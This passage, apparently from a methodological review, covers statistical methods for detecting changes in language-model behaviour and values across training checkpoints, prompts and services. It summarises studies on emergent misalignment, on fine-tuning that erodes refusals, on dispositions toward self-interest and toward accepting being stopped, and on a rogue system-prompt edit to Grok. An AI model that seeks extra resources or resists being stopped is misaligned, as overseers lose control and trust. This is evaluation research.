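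With yes-or-no scores, the analyst can count flips, the questions that get different scores in two runs. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 test questions. Repeating the identical command flipped 1.31% of the scores, about 330 questions, but changed overall accuracy by only 0.02 points. Switching to different software, different hardware or a single processor flipped between 2.4% and 2.8%, although in theory none of these changes should affect the model.

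Kübler and colleagues tested these differences with a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the flips. If accuracy is unchanged, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction. None of the four reruns showed a significant loss of accuracy.

This test suits their question, but it could miss a change in a value concept. Suppose a model's standard of fairness moves from equality to proportionality. The model would start calling equal pay for unequal work unfair and unequal pay for unequal work fair. If both flips were equally common, the share of "fair" answers would stay the same and the test would not detect the change. Comparing the flip rate between rounds with the flip rate between two samples from the same round would reveal it. Those two samples should also include any hardware or software differences that exist between the rounds, since such differences roughly doubled the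 flip rate in Kübler and colleagues' tests.

### Testing after every training round

A developer who monitors a model will probably want to test it after each round of training. If the model hasn't changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm from five tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With twenty tests, it is 64%. The exact figures differ if all the tests share one sample from round 0.

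The same problem occurs within one comparison if the analyst keeps adding answers and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The false alarm rate is about 14% with five equally spaced checks and approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied the common monitoring practice of repeating an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores each time a new score arrives. The practice produced a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams that did contain a change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

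Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a test that remains valid whenever the analyst stops. It treats the evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the two models differ. For each new prompt, both models answer and a scoring function rates the answers b and b′. The gambler's wealth W is then multiplied by

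(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

φ is a small neural network trained on earlier answers to tell the models apart, and ε is the largest change the analyst will tolerate. When ε is zero, the test checks for any difference in the scores.

Suppose each bet multiplies the wealth by either 1.2 or 0.8. If the models are the same, both outcomes are equally likely, so wealth doesn't grow on average. If the first outcome happens 70% of the time, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 50 prompts.

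The test reports a change when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk of a false alarm. A gambler who starts with 1 unit, can't go into debt and plays a game that is at best fair will have at most 1 unit on average, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, then 20 times the probability of reaching it can't exceed 1, so that probability is at most 5%, however often the analyst looks. This is Ville's inequality.

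Richter and colleagues checked the false alarm rate by comparing Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with themselves, using different random seeds and scoring the answers for toxicity. The rate stayed below 5% for all three, but each test ran only 24 times, so this means at most one false alarm per model. The mathematical guarantee is therefore stronger evidence than the experiment. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on unsafe answers, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the checkpoints closest to the original.

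In the "fairness" example, the analyst could carry one gambler's wealth through all five rounds, collecting fresh answers from round 0 for every bet. If wealth ever reached 20, the analyst could conclude that at least one round so far differed from round 0. If the analyst instead restarted with 1 unit at each round, the problem of multiple tests would return unless they raised each round's threshold to 100.

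A valid stopping rule doesn't help if the judge changes. A company may update the model behind a judge without notice, and the new version may score the same answers differently. Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. Since those answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of a Gemini judge with another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

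### Allowing for small changes

Richter and colleagues also measured the effect of changing Llama 3's sampling settings while keeping its weights the same. They raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, increased the maximum length from 100 to 250 tokens, and lowered top-p from 0.9 to 0.7. Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches the given value. The toxicity scores moved by 0.0038 on the test's distance measure, compared with 0.076 for a version of the model trained to refuse fewer requests.

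They then used 0.0038 as the tolerance ε, so that the test would ignore differences no larger than those from the new settings. With 4,000 samples per test, it still detected all five versions of the model they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing code.

A study of "fairness" shouldn't rely on this figure. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, while lowering top-p removes many of them, so the two changes may have partly cancelled each other out. Toxicity may also depend less on temperature than a close judgement about fairness does. In the three-word example, changing the temperature alone moved the share of "equal" by 20 percentage points.

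The distances are also estimates, and for some fine-tuned checkpoints they kept rising as the researchers used more data. A tolerance based on a small sample could therefore be too low. It is safer to keep the sampling settings the same in both rounds and reserve the tolerance for changes in meaning that are too small to matter.

### Tests that detect any change

Some tests are designed to detect any change in a model. Chauvin and colleagues do this by tracking log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. They send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding, so the researchers average the values from ten requests on each side of the comparison and compare the averages with a permutation test.

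The method uses the probabilities themselves, so it avoids the noise of sampling tokens. The researchers tested it on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. It gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues that compares whole texts. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring of one model would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146.

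The researchers also monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a change, and the method can't distinguish an updated model from new hardware or software. In one case, the tokens had changed but their probabilities hadn't, which probably reflected a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into text.

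This sensitivity is a disadvantage when the claim is about meaning, as it was with the test by Gao and colleagues. The response to "x" contains no information about fairness, so a more sensitive test would only detect smaller irrelevant changes.

The method is more useful for checking the same-checkpoint baseline. When an analyst samples a commercial model on two different days, the company may have replaced the model in between. The measured noise floor would then include a real change. The analyst could detect a replacement cheaply by sending "x" at regular intervals throughout both sessions. If the log-probabilities shift partway through, the analyst should discard the baseline and collect it again.

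## Changing the prompt while the model stays the same

Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers to one fixed prompt vary. If an analyst rewords the prompt between round 0 and round 5, the answers may differ because of the new wording even if the model is the same, and repeated sampling can't reveal this. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct two versions of a question about the statistician Ronald Fisher, 168,700 times each. The model answered "yes" about 87.0% of the time to "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and about 94.8% of the time when the name was written "R.A. Fisher".

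In the paper's main text, the second question differs from the first only by the dots, but in the caption to the results it ends with "Was he a great man?" If the researchers used the longer version, the extra words may explain some of the gap.

An ordinary test would detect this gap about 80% of the time with 210 answers to each question, and almost always with 1,000. Its null hypothesis is that the two rates are exactly equal. They aren't, so the chance of rejecting it approaches 100% as the samples grow. The test is working correctly, but an analyst who used one spelling at round 0 and the other at round 5 would conclude that training had raised the model's opinion of Fisher.

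### A null hypothesis that covers many prompts

Acharyya and colleagues replace the single prompt with a set of prompts that the user considers equivalent. Their composite null hypothesis is that the "yes" rate for a new prompt falls within the range of rates that the set produces. To test it, they draw m prompts from the set, collect r answers to each, and do the same for the new prompt. The statistic is the smallest gap between the new prompt's rate p̂′ and any of the others:

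T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|, for j = 1, …, m

The test rejects the null hypothesis if T is larger than a threshold ε. A new prompt therefore counts as different only if its rate is far from that of every equivalent prompt in the sample.

The sample has to include enough prompts to cover the range. Suppose the true rates for equivalent prompts are spread evenly between a and b, and the new prompt is also equivalent but lies at the edge of this range. Each sampled prompt then has a probability of ε/(b − a) of landing within ε of it. Ignoring the noise in the estimated rates, all m prompts miss it with probability

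(1 − ε/(b − a))ᵐ

If the rates range from 40% to 60%, keeping the risk of a false positive below 5% requires 11 prompts with a threshold of 5 percentage points, or 29 prompts with a threshold of 2 percentage points.

But each added prompt makes a real difference harder to detect, because one noisy estimate close to the new prompt's rate is enough to prevent a rejection. Suppose the new prompt's measured rate is 70%, every equivalent prompt has a true rate of 60%, and the threshold is 5 points. With 100 answers per prompt, the test detects the difference 82% of the time with one equivalent prompt, but only 14% of the time with ten. With 1,000 answers per prompt, it detects the difference 99% of the time even with ten. The proof that the test works with large samples assumes that the number of answers per prompt grows faster than the square of the number of prompts.

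The researchers tried the test on variations such as "Professor" before the name, "worked as a" for "was a", and "biostatistician" for "statistician". The test rejected the version with dots far less often than an ordinary test would. It could still detect a change from "statistician" to "geneticist", and was better at detecting a change to "eugenicist". The experiment used about 24 million answers, which took 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $200. With fewer than 2 million answers, the researchers couldn't guarantee a false positive rate below 10%.

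A test that uses the composite null can miss real changes between checkpoints. Suppose the share of "fair" answers at round 0 ranges from 60% to 90% across equivalent prompts, and training lowers every prompt's share by 20 points. A prompt whose share falls from 85% to 65% is still within the original range, so the test would miss the change. Comparing each prompt's share before and after training would reveal it.

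### Comparing the meaning of open-ended answers

The composite test works only for yes-or-no answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use a permutation test for longer ones. They collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one, and embed each answer. They then measure the cosine similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt, and of every pair with one answer from each prompt. If the change has no effect on meaning, these two sets of similarities should have about the same distribution.

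The effect size is the difference between the two distributions, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. To get a p-value, the researchers shuffle whole answers between the prompts, as in the permutation tests on single words.

In one experiment, researchers put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles, such as a comedian and a child, to change them. With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests of medical roles was significant, while five of the eight tests of other roles were. With the seven smaller models, 7 of the 28 tests of medical roles and 6 of the 28 tests of other roles were significant.

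The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the p-values. For GPT-4, the medical roles had effect sizes between 0.20 and 0.25, but none were significant. An analyst who saw only an effect size of 0.22 might mistake noise for a change. The test may also have missed real differences. When the researchers kept the prompt fixed and compared other models with GPT-4, only two gave significantly different answers. With more answers, the effects of some medical roles might have been significant too.

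This test has the same weakness as the ordinary test of the Fisher questions, because its null hypothesis covers only one prompt. Acharyya and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to describe why Fisher was a great statistician, with and without the dots, and applied a similar test to embeddings of its answers. That test also rejected too often.

Answers to equivalent prompts can be far apart. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) measured the distances between nine older models' answers to paraphrases of the same requests. The average distance ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5 to 0.65 for GPT-Neo. Some of this is sampling noise, since the models ran at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3. These distances are between single answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.16 in the "fairness" example, which comes from averages over many uses.

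### Which changes to a prompt matter most

Interest in this problem grew after Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes in format could move the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points on tasks where the prompt included a few worked examples. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, the sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more examples and after instruction tuning. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separates the examples moved accuracy by 30 points.

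Both results concern tasks with correct answers. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of factual questions with three surveys of values and opinions. They changed the prompts in seven ways and ran models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0. Their measure of consistency is the share of prompt versions that produce a question's most common answer, so 1 means that the answer never changed. It averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for surveys. The table shows five of the seven kinds of change:

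| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Value surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different labels for the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout and spacing | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Reordering the options had by far the largest effect, but the scoring may have exaggerated it. When the researchers substituted new labels, they converted the answers back to the original options. For reordered options, they describe tracking only the correct answer, and survey questions don't have one. If they compared letters alone, a model that always chose "agree" would look inconsistent whenever "agree" moved from A to D. Running the models at temperature 0 may also have inflated small effects, because a slight shift in probabilities can flip the answer when two options are nearly tied.

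van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested moral judgements in particular. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and asked four models who was at fault. The table shows how often the verdict changed after trivial edits, after retelling the story from another point of view, and after moving the same instructions into the system prompt. The noise floor is the share of conflicts for which three identical runs didn't all agree.

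| Model | Noise floor | Trivial edits | Point of view | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21.0% |

Trivial edits probably had a small effect on verdicts, even though the researchers attribute most of the change to noise. The edits changed 7.5% of verdicts on average, which is below the average noise floor of 8.3%, but that floor is too high for this comparison. The researchers compared each edited version with the majority verdict from the three original runs. When a model's verdict varies between two options, a new run disagrees with the majority only one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs disagree among themselves. A fairer floor would therefore be about 3% to 6%.

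The system prompt figures come from 100 conflicts chosen so that four possible verdicts were equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other person, and these were the most stable. The noise floor for the 100 conflicts is therefore probably higher than the one in the table. A higher floor is unlikely to explain the 39% for GPT-4.1, because that model was the most consistent of the four across identical runs.

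The models also differ in which prompt changes affect them most. Moving the instructions changed GPT-4.1's verdicts more than three times as often as Claude's, but changing the point of view affected Claude more. Kamal and colleagues likewise found that the effect of each kind of change depended strongly on the model. Two checkpoints of one model may be more alike than two models from different companies, but an analyst can't assume that both checkpoints react to a prompt in the same way.

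### Sensitivity that comes from scoring or sampling

Some reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt for each benchmark. The usual way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 wrote out its answers and another model judged whether they matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

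The scoring method also affected comparisons between models. When four open models were ranked under different prompts, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the usual method, compared with 0.92 with the language-model judge. On a mathematics benchmark, carefully written rules that recognised equivalent expressions were about as stable as the judge, so the problem was rigid scoring rather than the lack of a language model.

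Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. For the other 27%, whether the model answered correctly depended on the wording of the prompt.

Questions about values also lack a correct answer for the judge to compare responses with. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), the judge only records the decision the model stated and doesn't answer the moral question, which keeps the judge's own concept of fairness out of the measurement.

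*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) examines the scores that models compute for possible next tokens, which avoids having to grade written answers. In most of the models tested, the prompt template explained more of the variation in these scores than the question did, so misread answers can't account for all prompt sensitivity. But the result doesn't show that templates affect a model's conclusions more than questions do, because a template that raised all token scores equally would leave the probabilities, and therefore the answers, unchanged.

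Sampling noise can also look like prompt sensitivity. If a model answers "fair" 70% of the time under every wording, rates measured from 20 answers per prompt will still have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper limit when the models' answers are random. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) separates the two sources of variation. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of ideas and repeated sampling 11%, but for the number of ideas, prompts explained only 4% and repeated sampling 34%. An experiment with one answer per prompt would have attributed some of that 34% to the wording.

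### System prompts and the threshold for refusal

Unlike paraphrases, system prompts are often meant to change the task. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how system prompts affect refusals in 13 models. They wrote eight families of system prompts, such as ones that tell the model to answer directly or to refuse harmful requests. Each family had a vague version, an explicit version, and one that also covered uncertain cases. The users' requests stayed the same.

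A system prompt could make a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or simply more willing to refuse both. Signal detection theory separates these effects. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

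c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

The average threshold c was 0.553 with prompts that encouraged answering and 0.302 with prompts that encouraged refusal. At a d′ of 2.4, roughly the average in the study, that drop raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. All 13 models had a lower threshold with the prompts that encouraged refusal.

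After accounting for the other factors, prompt family explained 28.6% of the remaining variance in the decision threshold, c, but only 8.0% in sensitivity, d′. Clearer instructions also lowered the threshold, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for the most detailed ones, but did not significantly affect d′.

The results are less certain for the three most advanced models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt, compared with 850 for the other ten. A small Llama model classified the answers, and a human rater agreed with 69% of the final labels in a sample of 105. Still, classification errors alone are unlikely to explain a consistent shift in all 13 models.

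If an analyst used a stricter system prompt at round 5 than at round 0, the resulting rise in refusals could be mistaken for a broader concept of harm. Calculating d′ and c wouldn't fully distinguish the two explanations, because a broader concept can also lower c. For example, if the model began to count embarrassment as harm, it would refuse some requests that the benchmark labels safe, just as it would if it became more cautious in general. The analyst would have to check whether the new refusals mostly involved embarrassment or were spread across all kinds of borderline requests.

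### GPT-4 in 2023

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Confino (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the share of correct answers to a simple mathematics problem, whether a number was prime, fell from 98% to 2%. The share of answers to programming problems that ran directly as code also fell, from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

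Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this reading in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The June version had started adding text around its code, so its full answers no longer ran as programs. The study counted these answers as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct.

All 500 numbers in the mathematics test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". If a model goes from answering "prime" 98% of the time to 2% of the time, whatever the number, its score falls from 98% to 2% on primes and rises from 2% to 98% on other numbers. Its score on an equal mixture stays at 50%.

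GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but the study provided no evidence that the model had lost ability. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that the newer version needed slightly different prompts to show the same ability. Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

Both mistakes could occur in a study of "fairness". If a program looks only for "fair" or "unfair" as the first word, a checkpoint that starts giving its explanation before its verdict will seem to have stopped judging. If round 0 labels every test case fair, a general tendency to say "no" will look like a new standard of fairness.

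### Grok in 2025

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), one of the questions was about a baseball player's statistics. The replies continued for a few hours. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, which directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

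xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI then published Grok's system prompts, and The Decoder (2025) noted that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. In July, after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", xAI removed a directive from the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

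The claim that an edited prompt caused the May incident comes from xAI itself, but the sudden start and quick end fit that explanation better than retraining. Anyone who sampled Grok's public replies on 13 and 14 May would have found a real and large difference. They could have correctly reported that the service had changed, but if xAI's account is right, a report that training had changed the model's political views would have been a false positive.

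Outside researchers often can't see a commercial service's system prompt. If the company offers an API that lets them set their own system prompt, they can test the model that way. Otherwise, their results apply to the whole service and not to the model's weights.

### The same prompts for every checkpoint

The analyst can avoid most of these errors by running every checkpoint on the same set of prompts, with the same system prompt and scoring, and comparing each prompt with itself. Suppose the analyst asks whether it is fair to pay two workers the same if one produced twice as much, and words the question in two ways. The share of "fair" answers might be:

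| | Round 0 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 80% | 80% |
| Prompt B | 60% | 60% |

This is a prompt effect, because the 20-point difference comes from the wording and training has changed nothing. An analyst who used prompt A at round 0 and prompt B at round 5 would wrongly report a 20-point fall.

The results might instead look like this:

| | Round 0 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 80% | 80% |
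| Prompt B | 60% | 40% |

This is a prompt-by-checkpoint interaction, in which the effect of training depends on the prompt. The change is 0 points under A and −20 under B, so the interaction (B minus A) is −20 points, and the average fall of 10 points describes neither prompt. Training may have changed how the model reacts to something in prompt B, such as its layout, or changed its answers to B in a way that affects how the scoring program reads them. A general shift in the concept of fairness should appear under both prompts, for example as a fall from 80% to 60% under A and from 60% to 40% under B.

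Percentages can create an apparent interaction when one of them is near 0% or 100%. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of "fair", the logarithm of the ratio of "fair" to other answers, by 1 under every prompt. The share of "fair" answers would fall only from 98% to 95% under one prompt but from 60% to 36% under another. The analyst should check whether an interaction also appears in log-odds.

Two prompts are too few to tell whether a shift is consistent. If nothing has changed and the prompts' errors are independent, ten prompts will all move in the same direction only about 0.2% of the time. To estimate the size of the shift, the analyst can average the changes across prompts. With m prompts and K answers to each at both checkpoints, the standard error of this average is

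√[(I + 2S/K) / m]

where I is the variance of the true change from prompt to prompt and S is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the true change varies with a standard deviation of 10 points and about 70% of the answers are "fair". Ten prompts with 100 answers each give a standard error of 3.8 points. Collecting 10,000 answers per prompt lowers it only to 3.2, but spreading the original 1,000 answers over 40 prompts lowers it to 2.6.

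The result also depends on which prompts the analyst treats as equivalent. Messing requires all versions to keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Some cases are still debatable. Acharyya and colleagues treated "biostatistician" as equivalent to "statistician" but "geneticist" as different. Retelling a conflict from another point of view may also give a model a reason to judge it differently. The analyst should choose the prompts before seeing the results, because dropping those with conflicting results would make almost any shift look consistent.

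A shift can be consistent across paraphrases and still not be a change of concept. If the model has simply become more inclined to say "yes", the share of "yes" answers will rise for every version of "Is this fair?" The analyst should also ask "Is this unfair?" A greater tendency to say "yes" raises the share for both questions, while a change in the standard of fairness should raise it for one and lower it for the other.

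## Training runs with a known amount of change

Running every checkpoint on the same prompts shows how much a model's answers have changed, but not which part of the training changed them. Answers about fairness might change after five rounds of training because of what the training texts said about fairness, because those texts were longer or blunter, or because any further training would have had the same effect. Researchers can separate these causes by doing the training themselves and controlling what goes into each run.

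### Stances during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training, which turns a model trained to continue text into one that answers questions. The model first learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then learns to favour the better of two answers (preference optimization).

The researchers took prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset and selected 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each checkpoint answered every question five times at temperature 0.7. For each answer, GPT-4o gave the probabilities that it supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. If v(t, s, T) is the average probability of stance s on topic T at checkpoint t, the drift magnitude between checkpoints t and t′ is

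M(s, T) = v(t′, s, T) − v(t, s, T)

If the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift would be 0.38. Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised that probability by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised it by 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

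The 0.38 reflects a change in format as well as weights. The researchers added "Response:" after each question for the base models, which had not yet learned to answer questions, but not for the fine-tuned models. The timing doesn't help separate the two causes, because the format and most of the stance changed in the same interval. Neutrality came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps, about when the researchers saved the first checkpoint.

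Comparing the two datasets avoids this problem. Both runs began with the same base model and the same added word, so the format can't explain why neutrality rose by 0.38 in one and 0.01 in the other. The datasets also differ in the expected direction, with GPT-4o classifying 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones as supportive. But the WildChat training set was more than five times as large, so the runs also differed in the amount of training.

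It is also unclear whether the WildChat model became more balanced about immigration or only learned to decline questions about it. GPT-4o was instructed to count an answer as neutral if it avoided taking a position, and 62% of a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples were refusals.

The shifts during preference optimization were smaller. This table shows the change in neutrality under three common methods, all trained on a popular dataset called UltraFeedback:

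| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change action | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Some of these changes seem too large to call minimal, as Bhatia and colleagues do. SimPO raised support for climate change action by 0.27, nearly twice the rise in support for immigration that they attribute to Alpaca.

The study doesn't include a noise floor, which would help to settle which shifts are real. Neither the main text nor the appendices compare two samples from one checkpoint, or two training runs that differ only in their random seed. In the appendices' comparison of judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers, so the results probably don't depend much on the choice of judge. But this agreement doesn't measure how far the stances would move if the researchers sampled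 or trained the models again.

Sampling alone sets a rough lower limit on the noise in these comparisons. Suppose the probability of a neutral answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, as in the earlier example on pairing. With 50 questions and five answers to each, the difference between two samples from one checkpoint has a standard error of 3.7 points and exceeds 7 points about 5% of the time. Sampling could therefore explain PPO's change of 0.05 on abortion, but not SimPO's 0.24 on climate change or the 0.38 from WildChat.

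In the study's best-controlled experiment, a Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. One training run rewarded the supporting answers and another rewarded the opposing ones, so the runs used the same texts in the same amounts and differed only in which answer they rewarded. With DPO, the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.53 in one run, and the probability of opposing it rose by 0.46 in the other. Because these shifts went in opposite directions, the general effects of fine-tuning can't explain them.

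With PPO, support changed by 0.00 and −0.02 in the Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat. DPO produced large shifts from the same data, which shows that the measure could detect change and makes PPO's result better evidence of stability. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts. For the Alpaca versions, the appendix gives identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen in every cell, which is probably a copying error.

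### Comparing every model with itself

Kaplan's study of disposition drift included several baselines. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The tests included 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needed, and 30 about oversight, such as whether it would accept being stopped. Each question had six paraphrases. A third test used 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A larger Llama model classified each reply as aligned or not. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between two models' shares of aligned replies.

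Every model answered every question twice. An earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), explains that this works even with a biased judge because both samples come from the same distribution. Any bias affects them equally, so the expected difference is zero.

Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest questions. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the expected 5%. It did so in one case for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

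These paired samples didn't capture differences between servers. When Kaplan tested the unmodified Qwen again on a later server, it scored 2.8 points lower on self-interest, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to −0.3. The result was significant even though the weights were the same. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, many of which were based on a misunderstanding of the question. Kaplan advises against reading differences of up to 3 points as drift when the models ran on different servers.

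The earlier paper describes a null test that uses much more of the software than sampling the same model twice does. The test runs the model with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them under a rule that leaves the full model's probabilities unchanged apart from rounding. A difference in quality that chance can't explain therefore points to a fault in the software. During development, this test exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

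One null comparison is also too few to estimate a false positive rate. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-8B through three rounds of training on its own solutions to mathematics problems and evaluated an untrained copy in the same way. They counted problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts and later solved at least twice. In one comparison of the untrained copy with itself, none of 25 problems met this condition, which suggested a false positive rate of zero. Across all 110 pairings of 11 such evaluations, the rate was 5.8%. With only four evaluations, the estimate could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four the researchers used. They did not have to run extra evaluations, because every training run in the study began by evaluating the same untrained model.

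### Separating the data from the training

Kaplan found that fine-tuning on correct medical advice, with no harmful content, cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with its reasoning switched off. If a harmful fine-tune had been compared with the unmodified model, this loss would have been wrongly attributed to the harmful advice. Kaplan therefore used the model trained on correct advice as the reference. Both fine-tunes used the same 6,000 questions and training settings.

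The results for Qwen with reasoning on show how the reference separates the two effects:

| | Unmodified | Correct advice | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned on self-interest | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Harmful requests refused | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |

Refusals fell by 24.8 points after training on harmful content. Training on correct advice lowered them by 8.5 points, which leaves 16.3 points attributable to the harmful content. Correct advice caused no fall on self-interest, so the whole 12-point drop from the reference is attributed to the harmful content. The refusal figures are less certain because they come from only 35 questions, and Kaplan had not planned to test the effect of correct advice on refusals.

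*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar contrast in GPT-4o. Training on bad advice in several fields made the model broadly misaligned (it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions), while training on good advice in the same fields did not.

A matched fine-tune also has to match superficial features of the text, such as length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Its misaligned answers fell sharply after only 40 safe examples and stayed rare when the risky advice returned, which made the model seem resistant to it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

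For the "fairness" example, a matched fine-tune would go through five rounds with the same number of texts, of similar length and topic, but without the factor that the analyst suspects. If that factor is the developer's filter, the matched run could keep answers at random instead of choosing the best. If both runs shifted by 0.16, the cause would be something other than the filter.

### The smallest detectable change

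The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a design would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. At the 5% level, a result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true change of exactly that size would be missed half the time, since chance is equally likely to push the estimate up or down. To be detected 80% of the time, a change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

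minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The table gives Kaplan's figures for three comparisons, in percentage points:

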